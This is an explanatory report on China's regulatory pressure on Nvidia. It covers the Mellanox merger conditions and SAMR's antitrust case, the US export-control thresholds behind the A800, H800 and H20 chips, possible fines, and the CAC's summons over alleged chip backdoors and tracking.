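# China's regulators and Nvidia: the Mellanox antitrust case, the H20 summons and the pressure on Chinese buyers

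## The Mellanox approval and US chip export controls, 2019 to July 2025

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. GPUs were first made for video games, but they also suit artificial intelligence, and many developers train their largest AI models on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, such as the A100 and H100. That demand has made Nvidia extremely large. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports revenue of $81.6 billion for the three months to 26 April 2026, up from $44.1 billion a year before.

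Between December 2024 and September 2025, Chinese authorities put pressure on Nvidia in three ways. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces competition law and approves mergers, investigated the company over a 2020 merger. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, cybersecurity and data, summoned it over alleged backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in its H20 chip. Officials also told Chinese firms not to buy Nvidia's AI chips.

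The merger case is the oldest of the three and is based on promises Nvidia made in April 2020, more than two years before the United States began restricting sales of its AI chips to China.

### Mellanox and China's say in the deal

Mellanox Technologies, founded in Israel in 1999, made adapters and switches that join separate servers into one large computer. It sold them for Ethernet, the usual standard for computer networks, and for InfiniBand, a faster standard common in supercomputers. Its customers included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Tencent, according to Caixin's *Beijing Puts Strings on Approval for Nvidia’s $6.9 Billion Deal* (2020).

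Such equipment matters for AI because a large model is too big to train on one chip, so developers divide the work among many. In a common arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes a different part of the training data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then average their results before starting the next step, and a training run repeats this many thousands of times. Chips sit idle while they wait for results from the others, so a slow network wastes expensive processors. With a fast network, a buyer can, up to a point, make up for weak chips by using more of them.

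Nvidia announced on 11 March 2019 that it would buy Mellanox for $125 a share in cash, or $6.9 billion, according to a company release published by AIwire as *NVIDIA Receives Approval to Proceed with Mellanox Acquisition from China’s Antitrust Authority* (2020). Both firms were foreign to China, but merger law generally applies based on where companies sell, not where they are based. At the time, China required a filing when the merging firms' combined sales were large enough and at least two of them each had more than 400 million yuan in annual sales there. Mellanox was far above the 400 million yuan threshold. It earned $372 million of its $1.3 billion revenue in China in 2019, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia’s China Deal Kept From U.S. Investors Raises National Security Questions* (2026).

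The parties also knew that a deal could fail without Chinese approval. Qualcomm, another American chip designer, had abandoned its purchase of the Dutch firm NXP in 2018 after waiting for approval that never came.

SAMR took nearly a year to approve Nvidia's acquisition of Mellanox. *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), by the law firm Akin Gump, gives the chronology. The companies filed in April 2019, but SAMR did not formally accept the filing until August. In February 2020, with the last phase of the review about to run out, they withdrew the filing and submitted it again, which restarted the clock. They submitted their final offer of commitments on 10 April, and SAMR approved the deal on 16 April. This was the last major approval they needed, and they had until 10 June to complete the deal.

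Nvidia and Mellanox did not compete with each other, but they were strong in neighbouring markets, and SAMR worried that the merged company could make customers buy its network gear in order to get its GPUs. It put Nvidia's share of GPU accelerators (GPUs for heavy computation, not graphics) at 95 to 100 per cent in China and 90 to 95 per cent worldwide. Mellanox had 80 to 85 per cent of the Chinese market for specialised interconnection equipment and 65 to 70 per cent of the one for high-speed Ethernet adapters. Competition lawyers call this kind of concern a conglomerate theory of harm, and Akin Gump noted that SAMR was more willing to use it than other large antitrust authorities.

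### The five published conditions

SAMR attached seven conditions, the Mellanox conditions, and published five. They bind Nvidia, Mellanox and the combined business.

The first condition forbids bundling. According to the Global Times reporter Ni (倪), in *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查*, when Nvidia sells GPU accelerators and Mellanox's high-speed network equipment in China, it may not force customers to buy them together or add other unreasonable terms. It also may not stop customers from buying or using either product alone, or give those who do so worse service, prices or software functions.

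The second concerns supply, and it is the one that later conflicted with American law. Nvidia must continue to supply the Chinese market with its GPU accelerators and Mellanox's network equipment on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. Merger authorities often use that wording to stop a dominant seller from withholding supply from some customers or overcharging them. But SAMR also gave customers, distributors and equipment makers a right to buy and stockpile the products for up to a year. In May 2020, more than four years before SAMR opened its case against Nvidia, the law firm Akin Gump wrote that it could find no earlier case in which SAMR had guaranteed stockpiling. It read this right as a precaution against tighter US export restrictions.

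The third condition requires Nvidia to keep its products interoperable with those of other makers. According to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal*, Nvidia's GPUs must work with other firms' network equipment, and Mellanox's network equipment must work with other firms' accelerators. A Chinese maker of AI chips could therefore keep connecting its chips through Mellanox hardware.

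The fourth condition preserves Mellanox's open-source commitments for two kinds of communication software. Point-to-point software moves data from one processor to another. Collective software handles operations that involve all the processors, such as the averaging step in training. Akin Gump linked this condition to export controls too, since customers can keep using code that is already public whatever happens to later shipments.

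The fifth condition protects other companies' secrets. A rival chipmaker that wants its accelerator to work with Mellanox equipment has to share technical details with Mellanox, which is now part of Nvidia. Nvidia must sign confidentiality agreements with these rivals and store their information separately. It must also keep its GPU and networking teams apart, which Akin Gump considered close to requiring Nvidia to run Mellanox as an independent business.

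The conditions remain binding until SAMR formally lifts them, as Reuters noted on 3 December 2026 in a report that The Jerusalem Post published as *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*. Nvidia could not ask for relief during the first six years. It has been able to apply since April 2026, and SAMR would then decide based on competition in the market.

### The two withheld conditions

SAMR's decision withheld the other two conditions, noting only that they were confidential. Akin Gump knew of no earlier merger decision that SAMR or its predecessor had published with redactions. Its lawyers guessed that the reason was national security, since some of Mellanox's supercomputing customers probably had military connections. They also mentioned an unsubstantiated rumour that the negotiators had discussed keeping the two companies' research and development separate.

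On 2 December 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, behind closed doors. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, published his account the same day in a committee statement (*Moolenaar*, 2026). He said Teter had revealed a secret agreement "not to onshore critical technology to the United States" as a condition of the Mellanox purchase. Moolenaar did not name the technology or say whether the promise still held. He is a critic of Nvidia, and in the same statement he accused it of "a pattern of disregard for national security" and called on Congress to pass export control legislation by the end of the year. Nvidia declined to comment to Reuters, which could not determine whether the promise was one of the two withheld conditions.

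Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered a question about the agreement at the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "It wasn't a secret, it's a non-public agreement," he said, according to *Huang Promised Beijing To Keep Israeli Tech Out of America* (Shalev, 2026). Huang did not describe its terms but said Nvidia had its own motive, which was to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel, where it had about 2,500 people at the time of the purchase and has about 7,000 now.

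The committees released the transcript of Teter's interview on 7 December, and it supports the core of Moolenaar's account. Associated Press' *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026) reports that Teter said Nvidia had promised not to move key Mellanox technology from Israel to the United States, after the Chinese regulator threatened to block the deal. According to Teter, the regulator did not want Nvidia to turn Mellanox's products into "U.S. technology" that Chinese customers could no longer get. This is compatible with what Huang said, since Nvidia could easily have made the promise if it already meant to leave the engineers where they were.

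The Associated Press also describes the concession as "redacted in documents", so it is very likely one of the two withheld conditions, though neither SAMR nor Nvidia has published the text to confirm this. The content of the other condition remains unknown.

The location of Mellanox's technology mattered because US export law covers goods that are in the United States or made there, and covers foreign goods mainly when they contain enough American content or are made using certain American technology. In 2020, some people in the industry feared that Mellanox equipment would end up on US restricted lists once an American company owned it. A semiconductor expert told Caixin that this was unlikely because Mellanox did its research and development in Israel. A promise to leave the technology there would have preserved that arrangement.

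Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that such a deal gives Beijing leverage over Nvidia and that American companies should not make one, China Money Network reports. His objection has some force for the hidden terms. It is weaker for the rest of the package, because those terms were public from the start and SAMR often banned bundling and imposed duties to supply when it approved semiconductor mergers.

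### The US controls, August 2022 to October 2023

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed an export licence to ship any A100 or H100 to China, citing the risk of military use. The A100 was then Nvidia's main data-centre chip, and the H100 was about to replace it. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of sales that quarter were in doubt.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, turned this into a general rule on 7 October 2022. The rule covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds, one for computing power and one, set at 600 gigabytes per second, for the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia made two chips it could legally sell in China by keeping the computing power and reducing the link speed. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed reduced from 600 to 400 gigabytes per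 second, and the H800 was an H100 reduced from 900 to 400.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, showing that a skilled developer could do a lot despite the chips' slower links. It connected the servers with InfiniBand. Chinese buyers could still get network equipment of the kind Mellanox made because the chip rules did not cover it.

On 17 October 2023 the bureau extended the licence requirement to the A800 and H800. It dropped the link-speed test and instead judged chips by their computing power and their computing power relative to chip area. The rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the US government told Nvidia to apply it to its data-centre chips immediately.

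Whether the Mellanox agreement helped Chinese firms get round these limits is disputed. CBS News (2026) reported on 7 December 2026 that it had helped state-controlled companies circumvent US export controls and buy thousands of chips. The Chinese filings behind the report, as China Money Network retells them, prove less than that. Greattown, which is majority-owned by a state-owned fund, disclosed in May 2024 that it had built a cluster of roughly 1,000 H800s on an Nvidia and Mellanox network. Another filing records several hundred H800s in Shanghai servers, in a deal worth at least $18 million that was signed in September 2023 and completed in November. Neither document shows when the chips entered China, and the legality of the sales depends on that date. Nvidia says it has always complied with the export rules. The filings do establish that firms with state links kept building with Mellanox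 equipment, which the published supply condition would have entitled them to buy regardless of what SAMR withheld.

### The H20 and the October 2023 thresholds

Nvidia responded to the new rule with the H20. The chip belongs to the same generation as the H100 and uses the same piece of silicon, but Nvidia cut its computing power to just within the limits.

The rule's first measure is total processing performance. It multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The multiplication puts different formats on one scale, because a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers:

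148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

The second measure, performance density, divides that score by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Its purpose is to stop a manufacturer from selling many small, powerful chips that each stay under the first limit. The H20's silicon measures 814 square millimetres:

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.91

The same sums for the two chips that the government restricted in 2022 give very different results.

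| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Total processing performance | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.44 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 |

A data-centre chip falls under the full licence requirement if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and the chip's performance density is at least 5.92. The A100 is just above the 4,800 threshold. The H100's total processing performance and performance density are more than three times 4,800 and 5.92, respectively.

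Below this the rule has a second band, for which exporters could use a lighter procedure and notify the government in advance. It covers chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that score 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 falls outside both groups. Its density of 2.91 is under 3.2, and its score is 32 points, or just over one per cent, below the 2,400 at which it would have needed at least the notification.

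By this measure the H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's computing power, so a buyer would need between six and seven of them to match one H100 on paper. But the rule no longer limited link speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second that it had taken away from the H800. The H20 also has more memory than the H100, 96 gigabytes against 80, and moves data faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. Memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model answers questions, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each word or part of a word it generates, and this often limits how fast it can generate them. The H20 was therefore a good chip for running trained models, though a poor one for training them.

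### The licence requirement of April 2025 and its reversal

The US government came to see those strengths as a problem in themselves. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that exports to China of the H20, and of any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed, now required a licence. On 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

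Nvidia had built up stock and ordered components for a product with essentially one market. It took a charge of $4.5 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, about a tenth of the quarter's revenue. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and it could not ship a further $2.5 billion.

The policy lasted three months. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that it was applying for licences to sell the H20 again and that the US government had assured it of approval. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the change to negotiations with China over rare earths, metals whose world supply China dominates. The US government issued the first licences in August.

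The Mellanox conditions stayed the same throughout, requiring Nvidia to keep supplying GPU accelerators to Chinese customers on non-discriminatory terms. But from August 2022 Nvidia needed a US licence to send them its best chips. From October 2023 the strongest chip of the H100's generation that it could send without a licence had 15 per cent of the H100's computing power, and from April to July 2025 that chip needed a licence too.

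The Chinese regulator, SAMR, could penalise Nvidia for withholding chips that the US Commerce Department would not let it ship. How serious this conflict is depends on how the supply condition is read. If Nvidia only has to keep selling some kind of GPU accelerator in China, it met the condition for most of the period with the A800, the H800 and the H20. If "non-discriminatory" means that a buyer in Shanghai must be able to get the same chips as a buyer in Texas, Nvidia has been in breach since 2022 and had no lawful way to avoid it. China Money Network reports that Nvidia acknowledged in its filings that it had to keep supplying China under the agreement and also follow "applicable U.S. export controls". When SAMR later alleged a breach of the conditions, Nvidia told investors that the allegation concerned its compliance with those controls.

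## The antitrust investigation, December 2024 to December 2026

SAMR opened its case against Nvidia on 9 December 2024 with a one-sentence notice. It said it suspected the company of violating China's Anti-Monopoly Law and SAMR's own 2020 decision on the Mellanox purchase. SAMR did not name a product, customer or date, or say which of the seven Mellanox conditions Nvidia might have broken. It had kept two of the conditions secret, so outsiders could not rule out a breach of those.

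On 2 December 2024, a week before China opened its case against Nvidia, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. It also restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 entities, most of them Chinese, to its list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. The same day, four Chinese industry associations told their members that American chips were no longer safe to buy. Nvidia responded to the case by saying that it honoured its commitments everywhere and would answer regulators' questions.

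### The preliminary finding

SAMR published nothing more about the case for nine months. On 15 September 2025 it said in another one-sentence notice that a preliminary investigation had found Nvidia in breach of both the Anti-Monopoly Law and the 2020 decision, and that it would investigate further. It again did not say what Nvidia had done, and it set no penalty.

The notice had no immediate legal effect. Before a Chinese regulator can fine a company, it has to tell the company the facts, reasons and legal basis for the penalty and hear its defence. SAMR has not announced that it has taken this step.

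American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid that day for trade talks, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American delegation, complained about the timing. The Financial Times, citing anonymous sources with knowledge of the matter, reported that SAMR had reached its conclusion weeks earlier and held it back until the talks to give the Chinese side more leverage. Other Chinese actions that week fit their account. On 13 September, a day after the United States restricted another group of Chinese companies, the Commerce Ministry had opened two investigations, one into alleged dumping of American analogue chips and one into US chip policy as a whole. In the same week the CAC told Chinese technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

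### How obeying US law became a breach

The public explanation of the case has come from Nvidia, not SAMR. In its August 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) told investors that SAMR objected to the company's compliance with US export controls. Those controls had required Nvidia to offer "degraded products" in China, which SAMR believed "discriminated unfairly against customers in the China market". Nvidia had used the same words in May. The explanation dates back at least to its February 2026 annual report, judging by a summary from Game Industry Library (2026).

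The argument has four steps:

1. In 2020 Nvidia promised to keep supplying GPU accelerators to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
2. From late 2022 it sold Chinese customers chips that it had weakened to fit US limits, while customers in most other countries could buy the full versions.
3. Chinese customers therefore received worse products because of where they were, and that is unfair discrimination.
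4. Breaking the promise breaches the merger approval, and so the Anti-Monopoly Law.

Nvidia's account fits the timing of the case and the published supply condition, and SAMR has not contradicted it. Nvidia does have an interest in looking trapped between two governments, and SAMR may have other complaints that neither side has published.

Nobody disputes that Nvidia made the promise or that it sold weaker chips in China. The dispute is mostly about what "non-discriminatory" means. The Anti-Monopoly Law separately bans discrimination by dominant companies, but only when the customers are in the same position and the seller has no valid reason for treating them differently. Nvidia has a good defence by that standard. A Chinese buyer who cannot receive an H100 without a US licence is not in the same position as an American buyer, and a legal prohibition is about as good a reason as a seller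 could have. SAMR can answer that it is enforcing a specific promise, which Nvidia gave in exchange for approval, and that the published wording of that promise includes neither condition.

That wording also makes no exception for foreign export law. This was probably not an oversight, because the United States had already restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, and SAMR gave customers the stockpiling right that Akin Gump read as a precaution against tighter US controls. SAMR can argue that Nvidia knew the risk and accepted an unqualified duty anyway. Nvidia can argue that SAMR must have expected that US law could interrupt supply, because customers only need a right to stockpile if supply might lawfully stop.

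Nvidia could argue that it was impossible to obey both American and Chinese law, an argument China has itself supported in an American court. In 2005 American buyers of vitamin C sued Chinese manufacturers for fixing export prices. The manufacturers replied that Chinese law had required them to do so, and China's Commerce Ministry told the court that this was correct. A jury found against the manufacturers in 2013, but a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2021 because the companies could not have obeyed both countries' laws.

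Chinese law has since moved in the opposite direction. In 2021 the Commerce Ministry issued rules that let it forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified, and the legislature passed a law that forbids organisations from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies. SAMR has not publicly relied on either against Nvidia, but they make it unlikely that a Chinese authority would accept US export controls as a complete defence.

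Nvidia's prospects may depend more on who decides the case than on the strength of its arguments. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese competition policy, argued in *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism* (2021) that China's antitrust agencies have wide discretion and that companies seldom challenge them in court. She also warned that Beijing could use competition law as a weapon in its conflict with Washington. If Zhang is right, Nvidia would probably negotiate with SAMR rather than fight it in court.

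The finding of a breach is defensible on the published text, since SAMR bargained for equal supply and China did not get it. The breach is harder to call unfair, because Nvidia redesigned its chips twice to keep selling China as much computing power as US law allowed, and lost billions of dollars when it could not.

### Fines before and after 2022

Until 2022, the original Anti-Monopoly Law capped the fine for an unlawfully implemented merger at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, so Nvidia had little to fear from a fine. Regulators also used that provision when companies broke merger conditions. In 2014 the Commerce Ministry, which reviewed mergers before SAMR existed, fined the American disk-drive maker Western Digital a total of 600,000 yuan for two breaches of the conditions on one acquisition.

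The amended law took effect on 1 August 2022. It divides merger violations according to their effect:

- If the violation does not restrict competition and is not likely to, SAMR may fine the company up to 5 million yuan, or about $700,000.
- If it restricts competition or may do so, SAMR may fine the company up to 10 per cent of its sales in the previous year.
- If the case is especially serious in its circumstances, impact and consequences, SAMR may multiply the fine by between two and five.

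The first US restrictions on Nvidia's AI chips came less than four weeks later. Everything in SAMR's theory, as Nvidia describes it, therefore happened when the higher fines already applied, and Nvidia could not easily argue for the old limit.

With the multiplier, the largest possible fine is

5 × 10% × previous year's sales = 50% of previous year's sales

The amount depends on which sales count. Nvidia, whose fiscal years end in late January, reported $10.3 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, in fiscal 2024 and $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025. Its worldwide revenue was $130.5 billion in fiscal 2025 and $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

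| Revenue base | Revenue ($ billion) | Fine at 10% ($ billion) | Fine with the fivefold multiplier ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, fiscal 2024 | 10.3 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| China, fiscal 2025 | 17.1 | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| Worldwide, fiscal 2025 | 130.5 | 13.0 | 65.2 |
| Worldwide, fiscal 2026 | 215.9 | 21.6 | 108.0 |

The statute does not limit "sales" to China, so a fine based on worldwide sales is legally conceivable, but past decisions strongly suggest that it would be based on sales in China. In 2015, China fined Qualcomm 8 per cent of its 2013 sales in China, or 6.1 billion yuan ($975 million), for abusing its dominance. In April 2021, SAMR fined the online retailer Alibaba 4 per cent of its 2019 sales in China, or 18.2 billion yuan.

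The Alibaba decision also suggests which year's sales SAMR would use. SAMR opened that case in December 2020 and used sales from 2019, the last full year before the investigation. The same approach would mean using 2023 for Nvidia, which roughly matches its fiscal 2024. The most likely maximum fine is therefore about $1 billion without the multiplier and about $5 billion with it.

SAMR could impose even these amounts only if it showed an effect on competition, and Nvidia's own filings suggest that would be difficult. In August, Nvidia complained that its effective exclusion from China's market for data-centre computing had helped rivals build "larger developer and customer ecosystems". When the dominant supplier sells weaker chips, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers have more room to compete with it. SAMR's best answer would be that Nvidia's customers are harmed, because Chinese AI developers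 that have to train on weaker chips are at a disadvantage against American developers that can buy the best ones. But the 2020 decision was mainly about competition in chips and network equipment, and if SAMR can't show harm there, the limit of 5 million yuan might apply.

SAMR could also treat the conduct as an abuse of dominance, which carries a fine of 1 to 10 per cent of the previous year's sales and the confiscation of illegal gains. News reports about the case often quoted that range. An abuse-of-dominance case would let Nvidia argue openly that US law was a valid reason for its conduct.

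Nvidia could pay any of the fines based on its Chinese sales. It earned a net profit of $59.7 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, or about $656 million a day. At that rate it would earn $1 billion in less than two days and $8.6 billion in 13 days. A fine of half its worldwide revenue for fiscal 2026 would take about 165 days of profit, but no previous decision suggests that SAMR would impose one that large.

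### Orders against the networking business

Nvidia told investors that, besides imposing fines, Chinese regulators could restrict its ability to do business or issue "restrictions or other orders regarding our networking business, products, and services". That networking business came largely from its purchase of Mellanox.

Such orders could hurt Nvidia more than a fine, because by mid-2026 it had lost nearly all its sales of data-centre GPUs in China. It could still ship products that US controls did not cover, such as gaming and workstation GPUs, and the chip controls had never stopped sales of its network equipment. An order against that equipment would threaten some of its remaining business. It would also hurt Chinese data centres that have built their clusters around InfiniBand, which gives SAMR a reason to be careful.

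Under the Anti-Monopoly Law, SAMR can go further if a merger restricts competition, by ordering the company to sell shares or assets and restore the situation before the deal. It would struggle to enforce such an order against an American company and engineers in Israel, more than six years after the purchase. An order about Nvidia's conduct in China is more plausible, and SAMR has a precedent. In 2021 it fined Tencent 500,000 yuan over an old music merger that the company had not reported, and ordered it to give up its exclusive music licences. The fine was trivial for Tencent, but the order changed China's music streaming market.

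### Trade leverage and ordinary enforcement

SAMR has presented the case as an ordinary application of the law. That account gets some support from interest in Nvidia among competition authorities elsewhere. Nvidia reports that regulators in the European Union, the United States, Britain and South Korea have requested information about its sales, its allocation of scarce chips and its investments in AI developers. According to Nvidia, though, only the Chinese authority has treated compliance with US export controls as an offence.

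Two other SAMR cases against American technology companies point more clearly to bargaining. SAMR announced an investigation of Google on 4 February 2025, just as new US tariffs on Chinese goods took effect. On 18 September, three days after the preliminary finding against Nvidia, the Financial Times reported that China was dropping the Google investigation. According to the newspaper, Beijing was concentrating on Nvidia while it negotiated with Washington. SAMR never published findings giving a legal reason for ending the Google case.

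SAMR opened a case against Qualcomm on 10 October 2025, the day after China announced broad new controls on rare earths and less than three weeks before Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met. The case concerned Qualcomm's purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli maker of chips that let vehicles communicate with each other. In this case SAMR gave details, saying that it had told Qualcomm in March 2024 to file the deal for review, that Qualcomm replied that it was abandoning the purchase, and that the company then completed it in June 2025 without telling SAMR. According to SAMR, Qualcomm admitted these facts.

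If that account is right, Qualcomm broke a clear procedural rule, and many competition authorities would have opened a case. But SAMR took four months to open one, and announced it during a sharp escalation in the trade dispute. A case with a real legal basis can still be useful to negotiators, who mostly care about its timing and whether it can be dropped.

The published basis for the Nvidia case is weaker than that for the Qualcomm case, and the investigation has lasted unusually long. SAMR fined Alibaba less than four months after opening its investigation, and the 2015 Qualcomm decision took about 15 months. After two years, SAMR had not said publicly what Nvidia did wrong. The Anti-Monopoly Law sets no deadline for such investigations, so SAMR can keep the threat in place for as long as it is useful.

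### The promise to end the investigations

Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. In its account of the deal, published on 1 November, the White House said China would terminate its investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain, including antitrust investigations. The White House did not name Nvidia, but its description plainly covers the Mellanox case.

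China's Commerce Ministry was much vaguer. It said the two sides had agreed on how to handle the cases of certain companies, but it didn't name the companies or promise to close any cases. The ministry carried out other parts of the truce publicly. Within days it published notices suspending the new rare-earth controls, but SAMR published no such notice about Nvidia.

The White House account is nevertheless strong evidence that the investigations had become part of the trade negotiations. American officials evidently believed that China's leaders could end the Nvidia case themselves, without leaving the decision to an independent regulator.

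The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, when Reuters reported, in the article carried by The Jerusalem Post, that SAMR had yet to announce its final findings. *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026) reported the same that day. SAMR did not immediately answer Reuters' questions.

Nvidia's August filing is weaker evidence that SAMR is still actively pursuing the case, because companies often repeat old warnings to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. But between May and August, Nvidia revised nearby paragraphs about its Chinese sales and left the warning about the Mellanox finding unchanged. It would have had good reason to tell investors if SAMR had closed the case.

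The pending finding also complicates any attempt to have the Mellanox conditions lifted, because Nvidia would have to ask the regulator that has provisionally found it in breach of them.

Nvidia's next quarterly report, for the three months to 25 October 2026, should have updated investors on the investigation. On 4 December the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could not file on time because of material weaknesses in its internal controls, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026). *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (Combs, 2026) reports that the congressional testimony of Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, also contributed to the delay. The August report therefore remained Nvidia's most recent quarterly account of the investigation.

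## The summons over alleged backdoors in the H20, from July 2025

On 31 July 2025, while SAMR's antitrust investigation was under way, the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia had announced 17 days earlier that it expected to sell the chip in China again.

### The CAC's statement

The CAC explained the summons in one short paragraph, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives in English. It asserted that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, but did not say what they were or who had found them. It gave two grounds. The first was that US lawmakers had called for advanced chips exported from the United States to have "tracking and location" functions. The second was that American AI experts, whom the CAC did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies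 were already mature.

The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s it sold in China and to submit supporting material. It cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Xinhua, China's state news agency, was a little more careful in English, writing in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) that the chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks".

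The two grounds justify asking Nvidia questions, but they don't show that the H20 had a backdoor, because neither is about the H20. American lawmakers who wanted a law to make exported chips trackable presumably thought that the chips were not already reporting their location. The technology could also be mature without being in the H20.

The CAC may have had a May 2025 Reuters report in mind. In it, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who had designed chips as a scientist, described a planned bill that would have regulators track exported chips and stop them from starting up if they were not properly licensed. Foster and technical experts said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products. The CAC's wording is similar, but Foster described disabling chips as something for regulators to arrange in future.

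China's Ministry of State Security had already warned on the messaging app WeChat on 21 July that some foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, which a manufacturer could use to turn on a microphone or collect data. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips and operating systems.

### What a summons can lead to

A summons is a formal demand for explanations, and Chinese law does not ordinarily treat it as a penalty. All three laws that the CAC cited allow a regulator that discovers a significant security risk to summon those responsible, who must then fix the problem. The laws apply only loosely to a chipmaker like Nvidia, which sells hardware that other companies run. The relevant article of the Cybersecurity Law covers network operators, and the other two laws cover data processing and personal information.

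The Cybersecurity Law, as it stood in July 2025, set small fines for a supplier that failed to repair a flaw in its product or to tell users about it. The regulator would first issue a warning and order the supplier to correct the problem. If the supplier refused, or if harm followed, the regulator could fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan.

A cybersecurity review would have been much more serious than a summons. This separate procedure covers products that may affect national security, and the CAC's review office needs approval from the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission to start one on its own initiative. The CAC announced a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and ruled on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, and many other Chinese companies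 became wary of the firm. When the CAC summoned Nvidia, Geopolitechs noted that no Chinese official had yet mentioned a review, but called one likely if Washington kept pushing for location checks and Nvidia's answers were unconvincing.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal behind the summons was the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, both Republicans, introduced it in May 2025, and Foster is a co-sponsor. The bill is meant to catch smuggling. Nvidia can lawfully sell a chip to a company in Malaysia, but someone may then resell it to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has few people to check.

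As introduced in the House, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for advanced chips sold abroad, according to the legislative news service Legis1. The bill would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion and the department to study additional security methods, according to the Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published a week before the summons, also told agencies to explore "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. Five days after the summons, a senior US official said there was discussion of "the types of software or physical changes you could make", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). The CAC was right that Washington wanted trackable chips.

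The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). That case showed how unreliable inspections can be. The defendants allegedly shipped the real servers to China, then showed inspectors dummies with copied labels and serial numbers (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026).

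The committee also weakened the bill. The new text, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department a year instead of 180 days and lets it choose among several kinds of "chip security mechanism". These include periodic inspections, so the department could comply without requiring any chip to report its location. Rehman objects that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

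Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, still opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's own staff apparently thought tracking was feasible. Foster said in November 2026 that in technical discussions they had said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. The company had an obvious reason to keep quiet, because saying publicly that its chips were easy to track would have supported the CAC's second ground.

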